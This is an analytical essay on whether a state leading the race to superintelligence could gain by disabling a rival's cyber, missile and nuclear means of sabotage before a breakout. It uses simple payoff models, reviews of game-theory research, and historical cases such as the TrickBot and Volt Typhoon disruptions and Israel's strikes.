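Suppose that holding back is worth 0 to the leader, a successful dash is worth V, and a dash that sabotage stops is worth −K. K includes wasted investment and damage to the leader's data centres. If sabotage has a probability s of stopping an open dash, the dash is worth

*(1 − s)V − sK*

The threat of sabotage deters the leader if this is below zero, which happens when

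*s > V ÷ (V + K)*

A disarming attack lowers the probability that sabotage succeeds from s to s′. It also has an expected cost W, mainly because it might start a war. Disarming first is better than holding back if

*(1 − s′)V − s′K > W*

Let V be 100, K be 50 and W be 30. Sabotage then deters an open dash if the sabotage has more than a two in three chance of success. As in the earlier example, the slower state has five methods of sabotage, each with an independent 30% chance of stopping the project. Together they have an 83% chance, so an open dash is worth about −25 and the leader holds back. The table shows what happens if the leader disables some of the methods first.

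| Methods disabled | Chance that the rest stop the dash | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None (open dash) | 83% | −25 |
| One | 76% | −44 |
| Two | 66% | −29 |
| Three | 51% | −6.5 |
| Four | 30% | 25 |
| All five | 0% | 70 |

Disabling one or two methods is worse than dashing openly, because the leader risks a war and still faces a strong threat. Disabling three is not quite enough, but disabling four is. In general, the attack is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of successful sabotage below *(V − W) ÷ (V + K)*, or about 47% with these numbers, so some of the slower state's methods can survive it.

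The leader would not know in advance how many methods its attack would disable. If the attack had an independent 80% chance of disabling each one, the slower state would have about a 27% chance of stopping the dash, and the attack would be worth about 30 on average. Attacking would be worthwhile as long as the chance of disabling each method was above about 61%.

An attack that disables fewer sabotage methods than the leader hoped might not restore deterrence either. Once the leader has attacked, it bears the risk of war whether or not it goes on to dash. If it has disabled only two methods, dashing is worth about 1.5, slightly more than stopping, so the leader may go ahead even if it regrets the attack.

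### The prize, the penalty and the war

V is the value of superintelligence minus the losses from using it. Delaney's review for IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the United States achieve its aims against any rival, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with negligible losses. Even with a decisive advantage, a confrontation with China could divert resources from very rapid economic growth and sacrifice gains from trade. American cities would also be at risk if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. If these losses brought V below about 64, disabling four methods would no longer be worthwhile.

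If K, the leader's loss from a failed dash, were only 10, an open dash would be worth about 8 despite the 83% chance of successful sabotage, so sabotage would not deter it. But disabling four methods first would raise that value to 37. A leader may therefore disarm its rival to improve its chances, even when sabotage would not deter it. The attack is better than an open dash whenever it reduces the chance of successful sabotage by more than *W ÷ (V + K)*, which is 20 percentage points in the original example.

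Raising K above about 133 would make both an open dash and the attack on four methods unattractive. The slower state could try to do this by threatening ports or power grids as well as the AI project, if the forces behind the threat could survive the attack.

W probably matters most. With four methods disabled, attacking is worthwhile if W is below 55. Suppose the leader puts the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000, or ten times the value of the prize. If W included only the risk of nuclear war, a W of 30 would correspond to a 3% chance of war, and the leader would accept up to 5.5%. If it put the harm at 10,000, it would accept only about 0.5%. No government could estimate the risk that precisely, so a leader that feared nuclear war this much could hardly be confident that attacking was worthwhile.

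The risk of disarming first also depends on what the leader attacks. Wiping the computers that hackers use might be fairly safe, while disabling a missile force's satellites and command links could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Suppose that three of the five methods rely on hackers, and that disabling those three has a W of 10, but also disabling a fourth, the missiles, raises W to 60. Disabling the three would then be worth 13.5, while disabling all four would be worth −5. A leader might therefore be tempted by a limited cyberattack even if it would never attempt a full disarming strike.

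### When the methods share a weak point

The 83% figure assumes that the five methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose they all require the slower state to know which site houses the project. It has a 60% chance of knowing this, and if it does, each method has a 50% chance of success. Each method still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 58%. An open dash is then worth about 13, so the leader doesn't have to attack anyone.

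The leader may still prefer to disarm first. Disabling four methods is worth 25, as before. The leader could also target the weak point that the methods share, for example by blinding the satellites that would locate the site. If this made all five methods useless, it would be better than an open dash at any W below about 87. The slower state would be safer with two methods that used separate intelligence than with five that all depended on the same satellites.

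The two sides may also disagree about how strong the threat is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles, and that different parties will probably judge the balance of power differently. If the slower state thought it had an 83% chance of stopping a dash and the leader thought the figure was 58%, the slower state would rely on a threat that did not deter the leader, because the leader would act only on its own estimate.

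The leader's attack can also succeed or fail as a whole. A single flaw in software that all the slower state's cyber units used might let the leader disable all of them at once. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of disabling all five methods and a 20% chance of disabling none. If the leader can tell which has happened, it can choose to dash only after a success, and the plan is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50, compared with 30 when each method has a separate 80% chance of being disabled. If it can't tell, the plan is worth about 45. The leader therefore benefits from reliable information about the damage, and the slower state might gain by concealing what it has lost.

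### Hardening as an alternative

If the leader hardens its project so that each of the five methods has only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%. A dash is then worth about 38.6, so hardening is worthwhile if it reduces the leader's payoff by less than that. It is better than disabling four methods if the reduction is less than about 13.6. That reduction has to account for the time hardening takes, because the slower state may use that time to catch up or find new methods.

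A leader might both harden and attack. In this example, a hardened leader that also disables four methods gets 55 minus the cost of hardening, which is about 16 more than it could get from hardening alone. In the previous section's example, hardening made an attack unnecessary because it left less for the attack to improve. Here, it only reduces the highest acceptable W from 55 to about 46, so partial hardening may not protect the slower state's forces.

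### How long the attack has to work

If superintelligence would give its owner a veto over sabotage, as Mazarr argues, the effects of a disarming attack only have to last until the breakout is complete. If the slower state needs six months to recover, a three-month breakout finishes with three months to spare, and disabling four methods is still worth 25.

If the breakout takes nine months, the slower state recovers all five methods in time to use them. The leader has risked a war and still faces an 83% chance of failure, so the plan is worth about −55. The leader could attack again after six months, but two attacks would subtract 60 from the plan's value and leave it at −5, even if the second worked as well as the first. It probably wouldn't, because the slower state would be on alert. A 15-month breakout would require three attacks and be worth −35.

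The leader will not know exactly how long its breakout will take. If the breakout finishes within six months, the plan is worth 25. If it takes longer, the plan is worth about −55. The leader therefore needs to be at least 69% sure of finishing in time. Delaney estimates that the breakout will take months to years, a range too wide to give anyone that much confidence. A government might be more certain once its AI systems had begun to automate research and it could measure how fast they were improving.

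Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI could transform the strategic situation faster, within weeks or months, or that governments could at least believe it could. A breakout that short would end before the rival could finish almost any repairs, though it might also make an attack unnecessary, as in the earlier two-month example.

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a quick and visible move to AGI could be safer than a slow one. She thinks most of the danger comes from a long period in which states misread each other because they cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions. Visible progress might prevent some accidental wars. But an attack to keep a rival from sabotaging a rapid push to AGI would be deliberate, and a leading state that could see it was close to AGI would have more reason to launch one.

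A long breakout would protect the slower state less if the leader's defences improved during it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of the difficult parts of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The slower state might then recover its hackers after six months and find the leader's networks much harder to enter. In the nine-month example, suppose one method survives the attack and keeps its 30% chance of working, while the other four return with a 10% chance each. The attack is still worth about −11. If the four return with only a 5% chance each, it is worth about 5.

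### Why a nuclear first strike is harder to justify

Tan includes a simple model of a nuclear first strike that has almost the same form as the model here. If the attacker has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, suffers a loss D if it fails, and pays a cost I to attack, the strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

*(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π*

With a 70% chance of success, a loss of 50 and a cost of 30, disarming first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 64. The threshold for disabling four methods of sabotage is the same because the calculation is the same. But nuclear retaliation would do far more harm than a failed AI project. If the loss (D) is 10,000, the prize has to be worth more than about 4,300. With that loss and a prize of 100, the attacker would have to be more than 99% sure of success.

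The time a rival needs to recover makes the difference larger. Disabling a country's nuclear missiles for six months gains an attacker little unless it can win the war or impose a settlement in that time, because the country can still retaliate once it recovers them. If a country loses its hackers for six months, the leader may have completed its AI breakout by the time they are back.

The leader could disable every method of sabotage and still face a rival with a nuclear arsenal, which is why W could be so high. In a review for IAPS, Delaney doubts that even early superintelligence could remove this danger. He gives the example of tiny AI-powered drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects that such an attack could still leave dozens of warheads ready to use. The leader has to judge how likely the rival is to use its nuclear weapons if it has lost its satellites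 and hackers but has not suffered a nuclear attack.

### If holding back is dangerous too

So far, the leader has lost nothing in this model by holding back. That is reasonable if its rival also holds back, but the leader may fear that the slower state will race ahead. Suppose this fear lowers the value of restraint to −30. The leader then prefers an open dash, at −25, and disabling only three methods of sabotage is better still, at −6.5. Without this fear, the leader would prefer restraint to both.

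Most published models of the AI race focus on this fear. None clearly includes an attack on the means of sabotage, although one may. The closest work on war is less formal. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Disarming first is an attempt to secure those advantages.

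*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), sets out the game theory most clearly. Two identical countries choose, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and take less care over safety. The first to develop AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration also makes a disaster more likely, which gives both countries an expected loss of c.

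Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and expect 50 each, although mutual caution would give them 60. If c is 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is stable too, so each country has to trust the other to be cautious.

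Neither country in the report can interfere with the other's project, but sabotage would reduce the advantage of accelerating and so raise x. When c is 10, mutual caution becomes stable if sabotage raises the cautious country's chance of being first from 30% to above 37.5%. A disarming attack would lower that chance again and restore the reason to race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that runs in rounds until someone develops AGI. Countries receive smaller benefits from AI along the way, and caution can be stable if it brings enough of them. Suppose A, B and x are as before, c is 10, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. For caution to be stable, a cautious country has to earn about 0.7 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI is close, which is also when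 a disarming attack would have to work for the shortest time.

The report's main limitation here is that it models the two countries as equals that move at the same time with the same information. A leader that attacks to disarm its rival is probably stronger, moves first and depends on secrecy. A model of disarming first would therefore need unequal payoffs, hidden information and sequential moves, all of which the report lists as possible extensions.

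### When catastrophe does not restrain the race

Tan finds that the prospect of a shared catastrophe would not restrain a race. His finding rests on two thresholds for the value of the prize. Suppose AGI costs 30 to deploy and has a 70% chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, each country prefers going first to coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43. If a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000, deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize exceeds about 471. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries race even though the one that deploys expects a net loss.

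Similarly, if the leader thinks war with the slower state is coming whatever it does, it has no reason to count all the damage from that war against attacking. W then includes only the extra harm from starting the war sooner or making it worse. A leader that expected war over Taiwan, for example, might see little additional danger in disabling China's satellites first. But if the leader is wrong, its attack could cause a war that would not otherwise have happened.

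Confidence in one's own safety standards makes the problem worse. To calculate the extra value of going first, Tan multiplies the harm from a catastrophe by the difference between the two countries' chances of deploying AGI safely. If the harm is 1,000 and the leader thinks its own chance is five percentage points higher, going first is worth an extra 50. A leader that wanted to prevent a catastrophe could therefore have a stronger reason to disarm a rival it considered reckless.

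Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to disarm first. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the advantage of going first. In the model used here, giving away slightly more than a third of the prize would reduce V from 100 to below 64, and disabling four methods would no longer be worthwhile. The slower state would also have less to fear from an American or Chinese breakout, but it would have to believe that the leader would keep its promise to share after becoming dominant.

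In Tan's model, neither country can sabotage the other or attack its means of sabotage. His nuclear example includes a disarming strike, but only to show that fear of retaliation can restrain an attacker when the risk of a shared catastrophe would not. He thinks the AGI race has no equivalent of a credible second strike. The threat of sabotage might serve as one, but a leader that could remove that threat would be back in the race Tan describes.

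### The size of the lead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that one country is ahead, which matters a great deal for disarming first. Each country can pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If it would be less severe, the country in front may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it. The pressure to race is strongest when the two are nearly equal, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins.

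This complicates the argument for keeping the gap small. Near-equality reduces the value of a breakout if the loser can still defend itself, but it also makes a sprint more likely to decide the race. If the loser faced domination, two equal rivals might have very strong reasons to race and to disable each other's means of sabotage. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. Strong nuclear forces and protected infrastructure limit what the winner can do, so they may reduce these incentives more reliably than equal numbers of chips would.

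Their results also depend on how sure the countries are of reaching superintelligence. When they are less sure, pausing makes sense under a wider range of conditions, because neither country can be confident that a sprint will succeed. Uncertainty should also make disarming first less attractive, because the leader would be risking a war for superintelligence it might not achieve.

### Root's sabotage game

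*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root of RAND (2026), presents the model that comes closest to including a disarming attack. The model starts as a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable.

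Root's result on repeated rounds contrasts with that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that repetition can support restraint. Repetition helps when a country that cheats today expects to be punished later. If a breakthrough could put the cheater beyond punishment, that prospect deters much less, which may explain part of the difference. However, Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

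The paper's abstract does not specify the target of the preemptive strikes. A strike on the other side's AI project would be severe sabotage, while a strike on its hackers or missiles would be a disarming attack in the sense used here. The two could have opposite effects on a race, since the first would slow the victim's AI project and the second would protect the attacker's project so that it could continue.

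Restraint is also worth less in Root's basic game, because both sides carry out sabotage in equilibrium, whereas MAIM's proponents hope that states will mostly hold it in reserve. A leader that held back would still suffer some sabotage. If that gave the leader a payoff of −10, disabling three methods would be better, at −6.5, so even a fairly ineffective disarming attack would be better than holding back.

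## Can the slower state's means of sabotage be found and disabled?

A leader has to find its rival's means of sabotage before it can disable them. A satellite can photograph a missile on a truck, but it can't detect a stolen password or a technician's agreement to help the rival. In the model of the leader's choice, an attack was worthwhile if it cut the chance of successful sabotage below about 47%, so it could be worthwhile even if the leader missed some of those means. How much the leader would miss depends on whether it is looking for hackers, insiders, missiles or nuclear weapons.

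### What a takedown takes down

A state's hackers need relays, footholds and exploits all at once. Relays, usually hijacked home routers and similar devices, make their traffic hard to trace. Footholds, such as stolen passwords or hidden programs, keep them inside the networks they target. Exploits are ways of using a flaw in software, and the most valuable ones use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about yet. Publicly known operations against hackers have mostly hit relays and servers, which are the easiest parts to find.

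One of the best-documented operations was against TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that Russian-speaking criminals used to spread ransomware. TrickBot had infected more than a million machines since 2016. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in the autumn of 2020, someone with inside access twice ordered the infected machines to disconnect from the servers that controlled them, and also added millions of fake victims to the criminals' database. American officials told the Washington Post that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was responsible.

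Microsoft attacked the same network separately. Its investigators had spent years working out which servers controlled the network, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). On October 12, the company used a court order to cut off servers at 19 addresses. About a week later, Microsoft had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it knew of (94%), according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*.

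The criminals had been sending 4,000 to 5,000 messages per campaign, and after October 12 they sent about 1,000, according to Proofpoint figures in Dark Reading's *Trickbot Tenacity Shows Infrastructure Resistant to Takedowns*. But they soon recovered. New spam campaigns began within weeks. ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won’t be forever* reports that TrickBot was back in less than a year with a new strain that was better at staying on infected machines.

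The criminals did lose access to the computers they had already infected. "Their work got nuked," an analyst said in The Record's *TrickBot Operators Show Signs of Pivoting After Takedown Attempt*. That was a limited setback for criminals, who could rob other victims instead. A saboteur may need to be inside one particular data centre, and getting back in could take much longer than building new relays. The slower state would therefore lose more than TrickBot's quick return suggests if the leader found its footholds.

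Emotet, another criminal network, took ten months to come back online, according to Dark Reading, and Qakbot took three, according to ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown*. The last row of the table covers a Chinese state network.

| Network | Disrupted | Signs of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | Autumn 2020 | New spam within weeks, a new strain in less than a year |
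| Emotet | January 2021 | Back after ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | New campaign after about three months |
| KV-botnet | Winter of 2023–24 | Its replacement was already in use |

If the leader's breakout took eight months, only the Emotet operation would clearly have lasted long enough.

### Volt Typhoon

KV-botnet belonged to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group and the nearest real example of the hackers a slower state would rely on. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group has been breaking into infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland since mid-2021. Microsoft concluded in 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* describes how the hackers went unnoticed for about 300 days at a small Massachusetts utility,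 which then changed its network's layout to shut them out.

American agencies and their allies exposed the group in May 2023. The FBI then disrupted KV-botnet, a network of thousands of hijacked routers, and the government taught companies how to hunt for intruders. By July 2025 officials were claiming success. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency told a conference that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for years and had "really failed", according to The Record's *NSA*. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that exposure had forced the hackers to abandon their old methods, but that the United States would never dismantle the Chinese hacking apparatus as a whole.

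Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, was less optimistic. He told The Record in February 2026 that the group was still embedding itself in American infrastructure, and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find".

*Silent Train*, published in October 2026 by Black Lotus Labs at the telecoms company Lumen, is the most detailed account so far. It describes a system of relays that Volt Typhoon has used since at least November 2023, shortly before the first action against KV-botnet. The system had been running for about 20 months when Walter spoke. She may have been right about the footholds her agency knew of, but the group had not given up.

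Silent Train is hard to attack because so little of it lasts. The hackers break into a series of routers and other devices, go through them to reach a single target, and then discard the chain. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that they often stay in the target's network for only hours or minutes and erase their tracks before leaving. They also steal passwords that could let them back in later. They can build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes, so "there isn’t one network to take down", as lead researcher Michael Horka says in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

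However, private researchers at Black Lotus Labs watched this system for three years, warned hundreds of victims and helped uncover at least four zero-days. An intelligence agency with more resources might have seen much more. If it were preparing a disarming attack, it would keep collecting the hackers' methods without warning anyone, then shut all the hackers out on the same night.

Most of the known victims are also not AI projects. They include telecoms providers, defence contractors, water and energy companies, and universities with military ties. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also lists Energy Department facilities. A foothold in a power company could still help to stop a training run if that company supplied the data centre used for the run.

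The United States has similar trouble with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that spied on American phone companies. Two years after discovering the intrusion, it could not confidently say that the hackers were gone, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*.

### Attacking the hackers at home

Most of these operations removed Chinese hackers from other people's devices. A leader might do better by attacking the hackers' own computers, but it would first have to get into them. Ferren, in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, thinks this is difficult because China filters traffic at its borders, imposes security rules on network operators and increasingly uses its own technology. There are no all-purpose "cyber missiles", so each operation needs its own intelligence and tools.

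Ferren also thinks China can rebuild faster than the United States can disrupt. China's hacking is spread among military units, intelligence services, private contractors and universities. If the Americans dismantle one group's equipment, its work moves to another supplier. *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, August 2026) describes one such supplier, which scouts targets and provides relays as a shared service. Sharing makes recovery quicker, but it also creates the kind of common weak point that an attacker trying to disarm China would look for.

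The same month, federal authorities disrupted another Chinese operation, which had for years used hijacked internet-connected devices against key industries and federal agencies (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). A few weeks later, Ferren, Segal and Doshi concluded in *The Cyber Gap* that American operations had disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity.

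Leatherman described how the FBI seized control of a network of hijacked devices belonging to Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group. The Chinese company behind the network fought back without realising who its opponent was, and regained control. The two sides struggled over the network for a weekend. When the FBI put up a page identifying itself, the hackers destroyed what was left of the network. They apparently considered it replaceable, which suggests that destroying their equipment may not disarm them.

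This record is good evidence that a disarming attack wouldn't work permanently, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't work temporarily. The United States was trying to protect victims in peacetime, usually under court orders, and never tried to disable all of China's hackers at once. Ferren complains of an endless cycle of temporary takedowns, which is a failure for a country that wants to be safe from hackers. But two or three takedowns might be enough for a leader that only needed eight months, if it timed them well and they hit the footholds that mattered.

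AI could make the slower state's means of sabotage easier or harder to find and disable. Ferren and colleagues write that AI tools can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, but can also strengthen the same software on a large scale. They estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only months. A state with a larger lead might be able to find both the hackers' footholds in its own networks and a way into the hackers' networks.

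### Exploits and the people who use them

An exploit is knowledge, so the slower state can store it on a disk in a safe, with copies elsewhere. The leader can make an exploit useless by fixing the flaw it relies on, and AI is making such fixes much quicker, but the leader has to find the flaw first. The slower state will also keep discovering new flaws. According to Kapko, Silent Train alone has used more than 27 classes of device, so fixing the products of one or two manufacturers would not shut it down.

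The operators might be a better target, since skilled hackers take years to train. But they work in ordinary offices across many cities, and Walter describes an ecosystem of companies and universities in China that supplies the government with software flaws and access to systems. Killing enough of these people to matter would mean bombing a nuclear power's cities. Cutting them off from the internet would be less drastic, but any already abroad could carry on.

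A disarming attack might miss an insider. A technician who has agreed to damage a cooling system needs no relay, satellite or missile, and could be told in advance to act on a given date or after a particular event. The attacker would have to find this person among its own staff, through background checks and surveillance. An engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence reportedly helped get Stuxnet into Iran's enrichment plant, which had no connection to the internet.

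Insiders have serious limits too. Each can probably reach only one site and act only once, and developers may be able to undo the damage. Recruiting a replacement could easily take longer than the whole dash. A few insiders are therefore a useful reserve for the slower state, but they probably couldn't stop a large project by themselves.

### The price of secrecy

A deterrent works only if the other side believes in it, but hacking depends on secrecy. A nuclear power can test a missile in public and still have hundreds more like it. If the slower state proved that it could switch off a data centre, the leader would look for the flaw and fix it, perhaps within days, and the slower state would lose that ability.

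The slower state could sacrifice one foothold as a warning and hold back the rest. It could also rely on its reputation. When the United States exposed Volt Typhoon, China lost some of its access but gained some of the benefits of a public threat without having to make one, because the world learned that Chinese hackers could get into American power and water systems.

Secrecy also makes the threat harder to remove, because a leader that has found 25 footholds does not know how many it has missed. It could estimate the number by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 footholds, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's footholds, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five would remain.

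If each of those five had an independent 10% chance of stopping the dash, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%. In the earlier model, an attack is worthwhile if this chance is below 47%, so the leader would just have reason to attack. But if both teams used the same methods, they would tend to miss the same things. If there were another 15 footholds that neither team could see, the true chance would be 88%, and the leader would attack, mistakenly believing it was safe enough.

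The slower state can't easily check whether an old password still works without risking discovery, so it may be relying on access it lost months ago.

### Three attacks on an enemy's ability to hit back

Missiles and aircraft are easier to find than hackers, and there have been several attempts to destroy them before or while an enemy used them. Israel made the best-known attempts, and most of the figures for the recent ones come from Israel.

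On the morning of June 5, 1967, almost the whole Israeli air force attacked Egypt's airfields, leaving only 12 fighters to guard Israel. By midday it had destroyed nearly 300 of Egypt's roughly 420 combat aircraft, mostly on the ground. The remaining Egyptian pilots flew scattered missions over the next few days, but they could not protect their army, and the war ended in less than a week. Few disarming attacks have worked so well. The aircraft were parked in the open at known bases, and the Israelis arrived just after the dawn patrols had landed.

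Egypt learned from Israel's 1967 air strike and built concrete shelters for its aircraft. Soviet replacements for the planes it had lost began to arrive within weeks, and in October 1973 Egypt opened the next war by sending more than 200 aircraft against Israeli positions.

The militant group Hezbollah was a harder target. Outside estimates in 2024 put its arsenal at 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles, many hidden in villages and tunnels. On August 25, about 100 Israeli aircraft hit thousands of launch tubes just before a planned barrage, but Hezbollah still fired more than 300 rockets that day. In September, Israel blew up thousands of the group's pagers and radios, bombed about 1,600 targets in one day, and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah.

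By late October Israel's defence minister thought that only about 20% of the arsenal was left. Even by the lowest estimate of its original size, that was 24,000 weapons. Hezbollah fired about 250 on November 24, three days before a ceasefire, but it never managed the thousands of rockets a day that Israeli planners had feared. Israel had broken the organisation that was supposed to fire them, and for a while this mattered more than the number of weapons left.

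In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile force along with its nuclear programme. Its agents used drones they had smuggled into Iran to attack launchers and air defences in the first hours. Israel estimated that it destroyed or disabled at least half of Iran's launchers over 12 days. Iran still fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones. Its salvos shrank from as many as 200 missiles on the first night to at most a few dozen a day in the second week.

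| | What the attacker destroyed | What the victim still used |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Nearly 300 of about 420 combat aircraft in a morning | Scattered flights that did not affect the outcome |
| Hezbollah, 2024 | About 80% of the rockets, by Israel's estimate | Up to a few hundred rockets a day until the ceasefire |
| Iran, June 2025 | At least half of the launchers, by Israel's estimate | About 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones in 12 days |

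Israel could tolerate what Iran had left because Israeli defences stopped most of the missiles. Some still hit laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, one of Israel's main research centres, and the refinery complex at Haifa, which had to shut down. A leader protecting an AI project would have to be more careful. If defences stop 90% of missiles and each one is an independent attempt, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 missiles aimed at a single data centre gets through.

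Destroying launchers also reduces the rate of fire more than the total number of missiles fired. A limit of ten missiles a day makes a force much weaker in a 12-day war, but over an eight-month breakout it could still launch 2,400 if it had that many. The leader would have to keep hunting launchers throughout the breakout or end the war quickly. Iran regained its ability to strike, as its attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 showed.

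Israel had large advantages in all three cases. It had spent years studying enemies that were fairly close and had weak air defences or lost them early. China's missile force is far larger, and its launchers can move around a huge country. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that states can protect conventional weapons the same way they protect nuclear ones, by putting missiles on trucks and submarines and keeping bombers moving. He concedes that AI-assisted targeting would make this harder and that the defender would need time to adapt.

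Distance also limits the slower state. Few of China's conventional weapons can reach the American mainland, so an American leader might have little to disarm. A Chinese leader would have a much bigger problem, because the United States has long-range bombers and submarines that carry cruise missiles.

A state can smuggle weapons close to a distant target. Fearon mentions Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used 117 drones hidden in trucks and launched from deep inside Russia. A slower state could hide drones near a data centre in the same way. To find them, the leader would have to search warehouses on its own territory.

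### The case against a disarming nuclear strike

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers that can take off at short notice, and any buried warheads, all at nearly the same time.

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could make such a strike reliable. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would all have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If success required 1,000 separate steps and each was 99.9% likely to go right, the attack would succeed only about 37% of the time. A real plan would have backups, so the true odds might be better, but Fearon argues that the attacker could not know them. An AI could simulate the attack, but nobody could tell whether the simulations were accurate.

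He draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who makes a stronger claim. Geist argues that perhaps no possible computer, even a quantum one, could combine the data from all the sensors such a strike would need. The defender can also make the calculation as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

A country that feared a disarming strike could also hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities along drug-smuggling routes. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could move its missile submarines to Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves, and Fearon acknowledges that politics and bureaucracy could slow them down.

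Fearon also considers a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders. He thinks it would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An eight-month interruption would be long enough for a dash, but it is very doubtful that a cyberattack could cause one. As defenses, Fearon suggests isolating the systems more rigorously and using printed tables of random codes. In eight months, a government could also send officers to the missile bases by car with launch orders.

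He does not expect governments to launch such a strike deliberately just because AI has improved its chances. He thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

### The case that AI could enable one

The fullest opposing argument is the blogger pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which addresses technical feasibility but not politics. In its scenario, set in the mid-2030s, AI does most of the design work for new weapons and makes satellites and interceptors far cheaper.

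The attack comes without warning in peacetime, as in Lieber and Press's model, so the only targets that are hard to find are a few submarines at sea. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, arrive in less than ten minutes, but the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to understand what was happening and order a response. Better accuracy would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider the attack.

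Missile defence then has to stop whatever survives. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. China has roughly 600 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. If the United States fired two interceptors at each of 22 warheads, about four of those would get through, as would the eight for which it had no interceptors left.

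To have a 95% chance of stopping all 30 warheads, the defender would need eight interceptors for each, or 240 in total, even if the interceptors failed independently. If each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys, the defender would need more than 2,600. Pimpale does propose building on this scale, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

Pimpale and Fearon agree on many of the defender's options, including decoys and larger arsenals, but disagree about who would adapt faster. Pimpale expects a state with better AI to answer each countermeasure before its rival can complete the next one. Pimpale still concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence, and that research eventually has to wait for physical experiments, however clever the AI is. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage would make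 any such advantage short-lived.

The most important detail for a disarming attack before a dash is Pimpale's estimate that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Current models are already well ahead of those Pimpale describes for 2026, so the lead could come sooner than the mid-2030s, but the leader would still have to build and launch 100,000 interceptors. A leader whose breakout took eight months would reach superintelligence long before the interceptors were ready. It could use them afterwards to extend its dominance, but they could not protect the dash, so Fearon's argument looks much stronger for that period.

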